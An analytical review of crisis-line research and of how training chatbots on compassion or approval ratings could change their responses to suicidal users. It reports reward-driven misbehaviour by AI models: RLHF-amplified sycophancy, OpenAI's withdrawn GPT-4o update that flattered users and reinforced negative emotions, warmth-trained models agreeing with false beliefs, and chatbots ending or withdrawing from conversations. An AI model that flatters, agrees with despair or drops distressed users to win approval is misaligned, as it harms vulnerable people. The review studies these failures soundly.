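The studies of calls and chats both link warmth to better outcomes but don't show that it causes them. The evidence for warmth therefore rests on weaker study designs than the evidence for safety planning, but it comes from crisis lines, and it's hard to think of a reason to want less warmth. A developer who trained a chatbot on compassion ratings would at least be rewarding a quality associated with good calls.

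Warm helpers don't reliably follow the rest of the protocol. In the calls that Mishara and colleagues monitored, helpers established a good initial rapport 81 percent of the time, but they often didn't ask about suicide. When callers reported suicidal thoughts, helpers failed to ask 46 percent of them whether they had a plan. Many of those calls would presumably have earned a decent compassion score.

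## Do people in crisis find the protocol cold?

Most people who have used a crisis line don't seem to find the protocol itself cold. Suicidal callers who felt a worker had looked after their safety well were more likely to say the call had helped a lot. Many complaints are about workers who sounded as if they were reading aloud. But some people seeking help object to the protocol even when a worker follows it kindly, mainly because they fear that an honest answer about suicide will bring the police.

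A protocol's content is the steps it requires, and its delivery is how the worker carries them out, including wording, tone and timing. Suppose a woman has just described her husband's funeral. One worker replies, "Have you had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days?" Another says that the funeral sounds unbearable and then asks the same question. If people dislike only the first version, a crisis line can fix the problem through training. If they dislike both, outside raters who mark down the question may be noticing a real burden on the person answering it.

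### What suicidal callers valued

For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 adults who had been suicidal when they called one of 12 Lifeline centres in 2020 or 2021. The phone interviews took place an average of 13 days after the call and included three questions about how things had turned out.

| Question | Answers |
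|---|---|
| "Overall, how much did the call help you?" | A lot 71.7%, a little 26.0%, neither helped nor hurt 1.6%, made things a little worse 0.7% |
| "To what extent did the call stop you from killing yourself?" | A lot 69.6%, a little 18.5%, not at all 1.6%, not at risk of acting 10.1% |
| "Since the call, have you had any thoughts of killing yourself?" | Yes 40.8%, no 59.2% |

So nearly 98 percent said that the call had helped at least a little, although two in five had thought about killing themselves since.

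Callers also rated how far the worker had done each of 12 things, from "not at all" to "a lot". The researchers combined these ratings into three scales:

- **Connection** covers whether the worker was welcoming, helped the caller explore their feelings, empathised, took time to listen and didn't seem distracted.
- **Collaborative problem-solving** covers whether the worker helped with the problem, treated the caller as a partner in finding ways to cope and empowered them.
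- **Safety assessment** covers whether the worker helped the caller talk about suicidal thoughts, seemed to understand how much danger they were in, helped them find ways to stay safe and helped them connect with their reasons for living.

The next table gives an odds ratio for each scale. Each step up the scale multiplies the odds of an outcome by that ratio. The first two columns compare only callers who answered "a lot" with those who answered "a little", because too few callers gave a worse answer for analysis.

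| Scale | Helped a lot | Stopped me from killing myself a lot | Suicidal thoughts since the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 2.09 | 1.64 | 0.76 |
| Collaborative problem-solving | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| Safety assessment | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.87 |

All nine associations are statistically significant, and in each one the outcome was better when the worker did more. Connection has the largest odds ratio per step, but the scales have different numbers of steps. Few callers gave low ratings, so the researchers merged the lowest scores, which left four levels for connection and eight for each of the others. If every step has the same effect, going from the bottom level to the top multiplies the odds of having been helped a lot by about 9 for connection (three steps) and about 21 for safety assessment (seven steps). The bottom levels of the two scales aren't equivalent, so these figures don't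 show which of the two matters more.

These scales measure content and delivery together. A worker who read out the suicide question in a bored voice would have followed the protocol, but the caller might well say that the worker hadn't helped them talk about suicide. The interview had no item on the suicide question alone.

Its yes-or-no questions about planning come closer to measuring content. Callers who had made a plan for any future suicidal crisis were more likely than those who hadn't to say that the call had helped a lot (76.6 against 59.0 percent) and that it had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves (73.4 against 57.1 percent). Callers with a plan for the hours after the call also found the call more helpful. *Suicide lifeline call components and caller satisfaction*, a smaller study of 75 people, also found that callers were more satisfied if the worker had introduced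 a safety plan and gone through it with them. About half of the callers whom Gould and colleagues interviewed were referred to a mental health service, but this made no detectable difference to any of the three outcomes.

None of this shows that the workers' behaviour caused the good outcomes. Callers who liked the worker may have rated everything highly, and the scores for safety assessment and problem-solving were closely correlated (0.71). Gould and colleagues point out that callers who gave better ratings also had fewer suicidal thoughts after the call, which gratitude alone wouldn't obviously explain. However, callers gave their ratings after they knew whether those thoughts had come back, and someone who has had a terrible fortnight may remember the worker less fondly.

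### Who is missing from the interviews

Workers invited 1,169 suicidal callers to take part, and 900 agreed to let the researchers contact them. The researchers selected 642 of these, choosing at random within each centre, and found 22 ineligible. They interviewed 437 of the remaining 620 and couldn't reach most of the others. The random selection shouldn't have biased the results, but refusals and missed contacts could have. Because of these losses, the interviews represent only a little over half of the callers invited, even after allowing for the random selection.

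A more serious problem is that the sample excludes many of the people most likely to have hated the protocol. The workers invited people at the end of the call, so anyone who had hung up over an irritating question never got an invitation. They also left out callers who needed emergency services.

Callers may also be polite when an interviewer asks whether a call helped. An earlier study of the Lifeline's chat service used automated surveys, and about two-thirds of suicidal users said the chat had been helpful. People who chat may differ from those who phone, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the way researchers asked. But the lower chat figure is probably the better one to compare with chatbots, since both services are in writing.

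Neither study includes people who never contact a helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a pilot in which 1,083 people with severe suicidal thoughts explained why they were unlikely to contact the Dutch helpline. The most common reason, given by 259 people, was that a conversation wouldn't help, and another 151 mentioned fears about the conversation. A protocol that callers generally like might still put some of these people off.

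### When a person sounds like a machine

A help seeker who asks whether the worker is a robot has probably noticed something about the worker's delivery. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for such moments in 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with the Vandrevala Foundation's helpline in India. Human counsellors conducted all of them, officially without AI assistance. The search found 1,157 conversations (1.5 percent) in which the client suspected the counsellor was a machine.

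The model also found possible triggers for the suspicion, including questions the counsellor hadn't directly answered in 231 conversations, repetitive replies in 188, impersonal replies in 161 and slow replies in 110. Even if these never overlapped, about 470 conversations would have some other trigger or none that the model could identify. Shah and colleagues say the patterns may partly reflect standard safety and intake scripts, but also busy shifts and counsellors handling several chats at once.

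The study can't separate these explanations, but its figures allow a rough check of the first. If safety scripts were a major cause of suspicion, one might expect suicidal clients to be especially suspicious, since they presumably get more safety questions. About 2.7 percent of conversations involving suicidality contained suspicion, which is above the overall rate but similar to the rates for family problems (2.7 percent) and romantic relationships (2.6 percent). So the figures show no sign that suicide questions in particular make counsellors sound like machines. The check is weak if the helpline asks everyone the same safety questions.

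Suspicion is an imperfect measure of coldness for other reasons too. Many conversations in the study open with automated messages, which clients may have mistaken for the counsellor's own. The rate of suspicion also rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025. Counsellors are unlikely to have become that much more robotic in nine months, so part of the rise probably comes from clients' growing familiarity with chatbots. Clients who find a counsellor cold may also say nothing or leave.

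The counsellors' answers to the suspicion reveal more about delivery. In 975 conversations the counsellor offered reassurance, and 54.8 percent of those clients became less suspicious, while another 27.6 percent moved on. In the other 182, the counsellor steered the conversation back to the client's troubles, and slightly over half of the clients kept pressing, ended the conversation or became frustrated. Returning to the client's feelings is normally good practice, but here it meant leaving a fair question unanswered. Counsellors chose how to answer, so some of the difference may come from clients who were already annoyed.

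AI assistance could make the problem worse. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) reports a survey of counsellors at the same helpline who used an AI copilot during chats. Of these, 21.4 percent said the copilot sounded robotic, and 16.1 percent mentioned clients who had asked whether the counsellor was an AI. Some blamed instant replies and perfect grammar. Counsellors can apparently arouse suspicion by replying too fast as well as too slowly.

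### Callers who felt processed

Interviews give a better idea of what a scripted conversation feels like. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (LaForge, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 39 young adults in Oregon who had experienced suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a crisis text line. Several found the conversations generic. One compared them to an automated customer-service chatbot and said that counsellors were "going through the motions of we need to ask this". Another asked a counsellor not to send breathing exercises, because they didn't help, but the counsellor promptly sent some.

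The breathing exercises show why content and delivery can be hard to separate. Helping someone find a way to cope is part of safety planning, but sending a technique the person has just rejected is a failure of delivery, because a worker who had read the message would have suggested something else. Canned text was also associated with poorer outcomes in the Dutch helpline's chats.

Some texters also complained about timing, feeling that counsellors hurried them towards resources when they wanted to vent or feel understood. Yet LaForge and colleagues cite studies of large collections of conversations in which texters were more satisfied when counsellors spent less time on rapport and more on goals and next steps. They suggest that good counsellors build rapport quickly, so that moving on doesn't feel rushed. Conversations may also stay in the early stages because they are going badly.

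The article states that nobody reported feeling worse because of a text service, but one of its supporting quotations comes from a participant who said texting had made them feel slightly worse as a teenager. Most participants described mixed results, and some kept texting despite their complaints. The interviewer told participants that she was a volunteer crisis counsellor, which may have softened some of the criticism.

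Complaints about phone lines are similar. For *Put your personality into the call* (2024), Trail, O'Gorman and colleagues interviewed 16 Australian men who had used helplines. One said that the counsellor's tone made him feel as if he had rung up to order groceries. Another joked that the counsellor could have emailed him the script. These men objected to the delivery, and Trail and colleagues likewise blame rigid adherence to protocols rather than the protocols themselves.

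One man complained that when he disclosed suicidal thoughts, the counsellor recommended calling an ambulance. He compared this to emergency-room triage by someone who never asks where it hurts. A kinder voice might not have helped him much, because he wanted the counsellor to find out what was wrong before deciding what to do, which the Lifeline's protocol also requires.

The same man thought counsellors should ask more direct questions in other parts of the call. He suggested offering men a list of possible troubles, such as work, money or a relationship, because calling is easier than opening up. Several participants also wanted practical steps after the counsellor had listened. Some of these callers therefore wanted more than comfort, although a sample of 16 volunteers can't show how common any of these views are.

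Staff who ask people about suicide report mixed reactions. In *Creating a Safety Net*, psychiatric nursing staff who assess suicide risk by phone said that direct questions angered some patients and relieved others. They saw asking as a way to acknowledge suffering. Helpline staff in *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* thought that a good relationship and open talk about suicide worked best together. Staff have an interest in believing that their approach helps, but the nurses' account is more credible because they also reported patients' anger.

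The most direct evidence on how people react to the suicide question comes from an evaluation of Samaritans, a British helpline, in which researchers asked people how they had felt about being asked. People reported both positive and negative feelings, and some felt embarrassed or surprised. An average compassion score for the question could therefore hide strong reactions in both directions.

### The consequence of an honest answer

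The strongest objections to the protocol's content come from Trans Lifeline, which collected 210 survey responses and 26 interviews from people who had lived through mental health crises. It wants hotlines to stop sending emergency services without consent and to drop suicide risk assessments.

Its participants described how the threat of intervention affects the conversation. One called the assessment "this gate that you have to pass in order to receive the help". Another said they always began by denying that they were a danger to themselves, even when actively suicidal, so that nobody would call the police. They then had to sound distressed enough for the worker to take them seriously. If many callers do this, the direct question fails at its main purpose, because the worker can't rely on the answer. Of the 75 survey participants who said they were unlikely to contact a hotline again,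 66 said one reason was that they didn't want to deal with emergency responders, including police.

Trans Lifeline also argues that risk assessments don't work, citing a review of 50 years of research in which they predicted suicide no better than chance. That is a good reason not to treat a risk level as a forecast, but a weaker reason to stop asking the questions. A worker also needs to know whether the caller has already taken an overdose, and asking can reveal that even if the answers don't predict later suicide.

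The sample limits how far these findings apply. According to Fordham University's *Trans Lifeline Project*, about half of the participants were trans and 56 percent were people of colour, groups that often have particular reasons to fear the police. Trans Lifeline also runs its own hotline, which doesn't use non-consensual intervention. These biases cast doubt on how common the fear is, but not on whether it is real. Some of the young adults in Oregon had the same fear, often because of stories they had seen online.

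The 988 Lifeline's administrator, Vibrant, replies that such interventions are rare. Vibrant's research director, Christopher Drapeau, doubted in CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* that a crisis line could abolish them completely, since a caller who has attempted suicide during the call may need medical help. Of nearly two million calls in Vibrant's data from 2019 to 2023, about 2 percent led to an emergency response, and around 1 percent to one without the caller's consent. Drapeau conceded that the data might not be perfect. They come from only some of the centres, mostly predate the 988 number and don't show how often police attended.

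A 1 percent rate of involuntary intervention is reassuring for an ordinary caller, but less so for someone about to disclose a suicide plan. Among callers whom workers judged to be at imminent risk, a quarter received emergency help without their consent, and another quarter received it with consent. Most people who say yes to the suicide question are not at imminent risk, so their chance of involuntary intervention is much lower than one in four, but they can't easily know that during the call. Even at 1 percent, the 15.8 million calls since July 2022 would have led to about 158,000 involuntary interventions, which is enough to produce many alarming stories.

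A worker might be able to remove this fear with an explanation, though not with a warm tone alone. Before asking about suicide, the worker could say that most people who have suicidal thoughts stay at home and make a safety plan, and describe when the line would send someone. Trans Lifeline wants hotlines to tell callers at the start of every conversation that the hotline might intervene. This would be more honest than the current practice Trans Lifeline describes, but it might lead some callers in serious danger to conceal more.

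### People who turned to a chatbot instead

Some people avoid human help for reasons that have little to do with any protocol. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot, mostly ChatGPT, in a mental health crisis. About a third said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time. A third feared people would judge them, and about a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. Over half had never tried a helpline.

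Forty-two of the 53 people were satisfied with the chatbot, and 60 percent went on to do something that crisis specialists would encourage, such as using a coping technique, seeking professional care or talking to a friend. Forty-four percent described venting, the most common use, and they seem to have valued the chance to say everything without interruption or judgement.

None of them reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot repeatedly suggested it. One person became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep. A referral is only a small part of a crisis-line protocol, though such accounts are sometimes taken as evidence against safety steps in general. One advocate whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed suggested that a chatbot ask whether the user has a place or person to go to tomorrow. That question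 is close to safety planning, and it continues a conversation that a bare referral tends to end.

The survey provides little evidence about how suicidal people react to a direct question, because only four respondents described turning to a chatbot while actively suicidal. Only people who had used AI in a crisis could take part, so those who had been happy with a helpline were less likely to qualify. The Indian helpline's clients were selected in the opposite way, since they had already chosen a helpline. Of the 1,157 who suspected they were talking to a machine, 250 clearly said they wanted a human and only two said they wanted AI.

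### What an outside rater would miss

The complaints differ in how much a better delivery could do about them.

| Complaint | Where it appears | Would better delivery fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tone or scripted phrases | Trail and colleagues; LaForge and colleagues | Mostly |
| Unanswered questions and repetitive replies | Shah and colleagues | Mostly, if the worker has time |
| Resources or an ambulance before the worker understands the problem | LaForge and colleagues; Trail and colleagues | Partly, through better timing |
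| Repeated referrals to a helpline | Ajmani and colleagues | Partly, but the person may still not want to call |
| Fear that an honest answer will bring the police | Trans Lifeline | No, unless the policy or the person's understanding of it changes |

An outside rater could notice the first two complaints in a transcript, at least where they show in the wording. Many help seekers would agree with a rater who marks down a safety question because it reads like a form. In one collection of conversations about everyday difficulties, raters' scores were also closer than experts' scores to the recipients' own ratings. A crisis line would be wrong to dismiss every low compassion score as the rater's ignorance of good practice.

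An outside rater can't feel the caller's fear. A rater may find "Thank you for trusting me with that. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?" both brave and kind, but a man whom police handcuffed after his last call could read the same words as a trap. For him, the rating would be too high. If the rater finds the question abrupt, the rating would be too low for a woman who has waited all week for somebody to ask. Outside ratings can therefore mislead in either direction, even when raters judge the wording accurately.

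A text helpline could measure these reactions by randomly varying what comes before the direct question. Some help seekers would get the question alone, some would get it after a sentence about what they had just said, and others would get it after a brief explanation of what happens if they say yes. Afterwards, the helpline could ask everyone how the question felt and whether they answered it honestly. It could also show the same exchanges to outside raters to see whether the raters prefer the version that made people feel safest telling the truth.

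## What would training a chatbot on compassion ratings do?

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in a chatbot. Nobody seems to have measured whether raters prefer replies that ask about suicide or replies that don't, so the calculation below can show only how much the chatbot's behavior would depend on that preference.

### From a small preference to a large change

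Developers often build reward models on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns choices between pairs into scores. It assumes that the chance of a rater choosing one reply over another depends only on the difference between the two replies' rewards. If a share p of raters choose reply A over reply B, the gap between the rewards is:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

ln is the natural logarithm. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 73 to 27 split gives a gap of about 1.

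The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies with high rewards, but usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The strength of the penalty is β. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact result when training strikes the best balance between reward and penalty. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) Training multiplies the odds of the chatbot writing A instead of B by:

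exp(gap / β)

Suppose raters prefer replies without a direct question by 55 percent to 45. The gap in reward is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of leaving the question out by exp(2.0), or about 7.4. A chatbot that asked half the time before training would then ask about 12 percent of the time.

If 55 percent of raters instead prefer the reply with the question, the same chatbot ends up asking it about 88 percent of the time. The table shows how often it would ask under other hypothetical splits and penalties if it started out asking half the time.

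| Raters who prefer the reply without the question | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 49% | 48% | 40% | 31% |
| 55% | 45% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 2% | under 0.1% |

When the penalty β is 1, this chatbot asks exactly as often as raters chose the question. A weaker penalty exaggerates the raters' preference. Even a 51 to 49 split against asking could cut the rate of asking from 50 to 31 percent, and a study would need about 20,000 choices to detect a split that small reliably.

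The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. If a developer skipped the pairs and used average compassion scores as the reward, a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale would have as much effect as the 55 to 45 split.

### What the simple example leaves out

Shapira and colleagues show that training changes a behaviour least when the original model almost always or almost never does it. With the same 55 to 45 split and β at 0.1, a chatbot that asked 99 percent of the time before training would still ask 93 percent of the time afterwards, but one that started at 90 percent would drop to 55 percent. If raters favoured the question by the same margin, a chatbot that started at 1 percent would rise to 7 percent.

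The example also assumes that all direct questions are equally welcome. Suppose nine in ten of the chatbot's questions are blunt and score 0.25 lower than a reply without a question, while one in ten is kindly worded and scores 0.25 higher. Raters would still choose the reply without a question 55 percent of the time. But training at β = 0.1 would raise the rate of asking from 50 to 56 percent, because the chatbot would drop most of its blunt questions and write many more kind ones. Shapira and colleagues note more generally that a few replies with very high rewards can reverse the direction of a change. The increase in asking requires a reward model that can tell the two kinds of question apart.

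Real training may also stop well short of the best balance, so the example would reach 12 percent only if training ran its full course.

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot, by having it write several replies and sending only the one with the highest reward. Even a small gap in reward can then have a large effect. For example, a chatbot that asks a question half the time might write four replies that differ only in whether they ask one. If asking lowers the reward even slightly, the user sees a question only when all four replies contain one, which happens about 6 percent of the time. Real replies differ in many other ways, and those differences would usually outweigh so small a gap.

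Shapira and colleagues tested their account on chatbots' agreement with users' false beliefs. They found that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that these differences in score changed behaviour in every set-up they tried. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't cover questions about suicide.

### When would the ratings do harm?

A chatbot trained on compassion ratings would learn worse crisis support if all of these conditions held:

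- Raters penalise a useful behaviour, or ignore it while rewarding something else that competes for the same space.
- The developer scores conversations with people in crisis like any others.
- No other signal is strong enough to correct the result.

A useful behaviour can become rare even if raters don't dislike it. Suppose they don't care whether a reply contains a direct question, but prefer a reply with an extra comforting sentence by 55 to 45. If a reply has room for only one of the two, the chatbot again asks about 12 percent of the time. If it has room for both, the chatbot adds the comfort and still asks half the time. Chatbots generally write at length, and length bias encourages this, so crowding out is probably a smaller danger for them than for a worker typing short texts.

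Because lay raters often miss endorsement, a chatbot that already agreed with people's despair might also become warmer and go on agreeing.

The condition about scoring matters because the formula applies to each message separately. Raters might welcome a direct question about suicide after "I can't see the point of anything" but find it bizarre after a complaint about a landlord. A reward model trained on plenty of both could train the chatbot to ask only when there is a hint of suicide. That would break the 988 Lifeline's rule of asking everyone, but it is a much smaller failure than not asking at all. A set of ratings with hardly any crisis messages would be more dangerous, because the reward model would have to extrapolate from ratings of replies to ordinary sadness when scoring replies to someone who may be about to die.

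A correction needn't be large. In the first example, a second signal of 0.20 in favour of asking would cancel the raters' preference, and one of 0.40 would raise the chatbot's chance of asking from 12 percent to 88 percent.

For the direct question, the first condition is the least certain. The survey in which people ranked chatbots' responses to suicidal thoughts suggests that ordinary raters may be quite happy to see safety steps. But a developer couldn't safely assume this, because a difference of a few percentage points can have a large effect.

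### What warmth training changed

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained chatbots to be warmer and checked what else changed. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the warmer replies.

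The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, but the size of the rise depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
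|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Someone who writes "everyone would be better off without me" expresses sadness and a belief that may well be false. The warm models did worst on similar messages.

The researchers also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models' shorter replies don't explain them either, since adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

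Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to copy examples, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about using approval as a reward. It does show that training for warmth can cause unintended changes, even when the training examples are supposed to differ only in tone. A developer who rewarded compassion might therefore also get more agreement, even if no rater preferred it.

The test questions had right answers, and none involved a person in crisis. The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals. So a warm chatbot might still refuse to describe a method of suicide while agreeing too readily that things are hopeless.

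The trade-off may be avoidable. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also made models easier to trick into harmful replies, and ask whether the warmth or the training examples caused this. They reduced the problem by rewriting the users' messages in the examples to be disagreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies. Crisis workers have to stay warm with people whose conclusions they don't accept, so examples of good crisis work might teach a chatbot to do the same.

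### What happened when users' approval became the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Reinforcing negative emotions comes close to agreeing with despair.

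The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As for the conditions for harm, users probably favoured agreement somewhat, and the signal that had corrected for this lost influence.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' reactions. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the training had rewarded. A check like that can't easily show that approval was the wrong target, though it can confirm that training raised approval.

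The GPT‑4o update is a serious warning but weak evidence about any single cause, because it also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from people judging replies to their own messages, and outside raters may care less about being agreed with. Still, OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even an uncommon failure would have reached many people in distress.

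*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a controlled test that better isolates the effect of approval. Users of a chatbot could react to a message with a "Love", and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions. They then randomly assigned users to a baseline chatbot or to one of two versions that gave the prediction moderate or heavy weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts. As the weight increased, the chatbot received more Loves and its tone became more positive and bubbly.

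The version with the heaviest weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily, though no user had asked for shorter ones. Perhaps the chatbot learned to say goodbye earlier because people often send a heart when they say thank you and goodbye. This is a nuisance in everyday use, but if a person has suicidal thoughts, the chatbot could end the conversation just when a crisis worker would be starting on a safety plan.

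Together, the two cases show that users' approval can work as a reward and still teach a chatbot things its developer doesn't want. The Love experiment is stronger evidence that the reward caused the change, while the GPT-4o case better shows how such a change can get past a large company's checks. Neither used compassion ratings from outsiders.

### Who judges chatbots trained for empathy?

Researchers who build chatbots for emotional support have chosen different kinds of people to judge them.

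| System | Human material behind the reward | Who judged the finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy-R1 | Counsellors' written replies | 20 members of the public |
| CARE | 2,800 choices between pairs of replies | 15 people with a background in psychology |

In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Chinese chatbot to answer long accounts of personal problems. They chose judges aged 15 to 60 from the general public because such people were the intended users. The judges ranked six systems' replies to 100 messages, considering whether each reply was fluent, identified the person's problem and feelings, gave comfort and made practical suggestions. On the researchers' own collection of messages, the judges ranked Empathy-R1 first 44.3 percent of the time and the next best system first 16.3 percent.

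None of the four criteria was about danger, so a reply could rank first without asking about suicide. The chatbot wasn't trained on these rankings, but a developer would still select for what the public likes by comparing several versions and keeping the favourite.

The reward that did train Empathy-R1 came from a second model, which learned to distinguish counsellors' replies from poor ones, such as generic phrases or replies with mismatched emotions. It rewarded replies that were similar enough in meaning to the person's message. A question about suicide might not be similar enough to a message about debt. Yao and colleagues also kept only human replies of more than 100 characters, which would probably have excluded a reply that only asked whether the person was thinking of suicide.

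CARE, the system in the table's second row, adjusts its reward as a conversation goes on. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides support into understanding the person's situation, responding to feelings and helping the person move forward. At each turn, one model sets how much each part counts and writes the criteria, and an AI judge scores the chatbot's possible replies against them. Leaving out ties, the psychology-trained judges chose CARE 51.5 percent of the time and each of two earlier systems about 24 percent.

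In CARE, the model that sets the reward's criteria learned from human choices. Before this training, it gave most weight to understanding throughout the conversation. Afterwards, it gave most weight to feelings until about the eighth turn, and also favoured feelings when the person's emotions were negative. Huang and colleagues class questions under understanding. People's preferences therefore moved weight away from the category that includes questions during the part of a conversation when a Lifeline worker has to ask about suicide.

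This is easy to overstate. A reply can both respond to feelings and ask a question, and one of the two chatbots trained with CARE's reward asked more questions than its predecessor. The reward also matched human choices only loosely. On 166 pairs kept back for testing, it scored the reply that people had preferred higher 59.4 percent of the time and the other reply higher 29.1 percent of the time, with the rest tied. That much noise could easily hide a slight preference about direct questions.

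Judges with psychological training might be more likely to notice a missing risk assessment, but only if researchers ask them to look for one. CARE's judges chose the reply they preferred overall. The researchers do say that anyone deploying such a system needs human oversight and clear procedures for high-risk conversations.

### A chatbot that stopped inviting people to talk

A clinical test of OLMo 2, an open chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, found behaviour that looks like the feared result. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven things, one per message, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or earlier self-harm. The participants worded the messages themselves and recorded what each of the chatbot's 829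 replies did.

Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but only 14 percent invited the person to keep talking about the problem. Invitations also became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5 percent at the first turn to 0.8 percent at the seventh. Rating each reply for compassion might not reveal any of this, because the replies still sounded kind.

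The chatbot became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the disclosures built up. It was also far more likely to name a specific source of help, such as a hotline, after a message about self-harm or a suicide attempt than after one about hopelessness. This looks more like referral than disengagement, although the person might not feel the difference.

Each turn added another disclosure, so the test can't show whether the chatbot withdrew because of the growing risk or just because the conversation was getting longer. Comparing these conversations with equally long ones about, say, moving house would help separate the two explanations. The test also covered only one model, released in early 2025.

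Newer models may behave differently, and not always better. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to score 49 models on ordinary emotional support. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 for knowing when not to give advice, but only 0.32 lower overall. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score for withholding advice by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. GPT-5 could evidently hold back but didn't by default, and the scores don't show why the default had changed.

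The same problem applies to OLMo 2. Its withdrawal could come from raters who liked replies that wrapped things up neatly, from safety training that taught it to send people in danger to professionals, or from the text it first learned from. In the Love experiment, a reward for approval made a chatbot end conversations early, and a rule about referring people to a hotline could have a similar effect. The transcripts would look similar, but the two causes would need different remedies.

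To find the cause, researchers would have to change the training. They could train three copies of one model, the first on real compassion ratings, the second on the same ratings randomly shuffled, and the third on the real ratings without any pairs in which only one reply asks about suicide. All three would respond to the same simulated crisis conversations. If the first copy asked about suicide less often than the other two, the likely reason would be how raters view the question. If the first and third both asked less often than the second, the cause would be something else that raters reward. OLMo 2 would suit this experiment well because its training data and code are public.

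## Which signals could replace or correct compassion ratings?

If an experiment showed that compassion ratings had taught a chatbot to stop asking about suicide, its developer would need another signal to train on. The table compares the main candidates. Each would catch some failures that compassion ratings miss, but a chatbot could learn to exploit any of them.

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses | How a chatbot could exploit it |
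|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' judgments | Whether a reply looks sound to a professional | How the person takes the reply and what happens next | Use cautious wording that clinicians approve of on paper |
| Written criteria, applied by people or AI judges | Whether the listed behaviours are present | Anything not on the list, and often how well the chatbot did it | Recite the steps |
| Help seekers' own change | How people feel before and after a conversation | People who don't answer, and later effects | Comfort people briefly, or lose unhappy users before they answer |
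| A combination | Several of these at once | Whatever all its parts miss | Collect points on the easiest part |

### Clinicians' judgments

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners helped OpenAI change how ChatGPT replies to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They wrote ideal replies, analysed ChatGPT's replies or rated the safety of those replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies. These reviewers found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

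The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, but they would often have agreed even by guessing. How often depends on the proportion of replies that were undesirable, which OpenAI doesn't give. If half were undesirable, guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, and 74 percent would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If only a fifth were, clinicians who randomly labeled a fifth of replies undesirable would agree 68 percent of the time.

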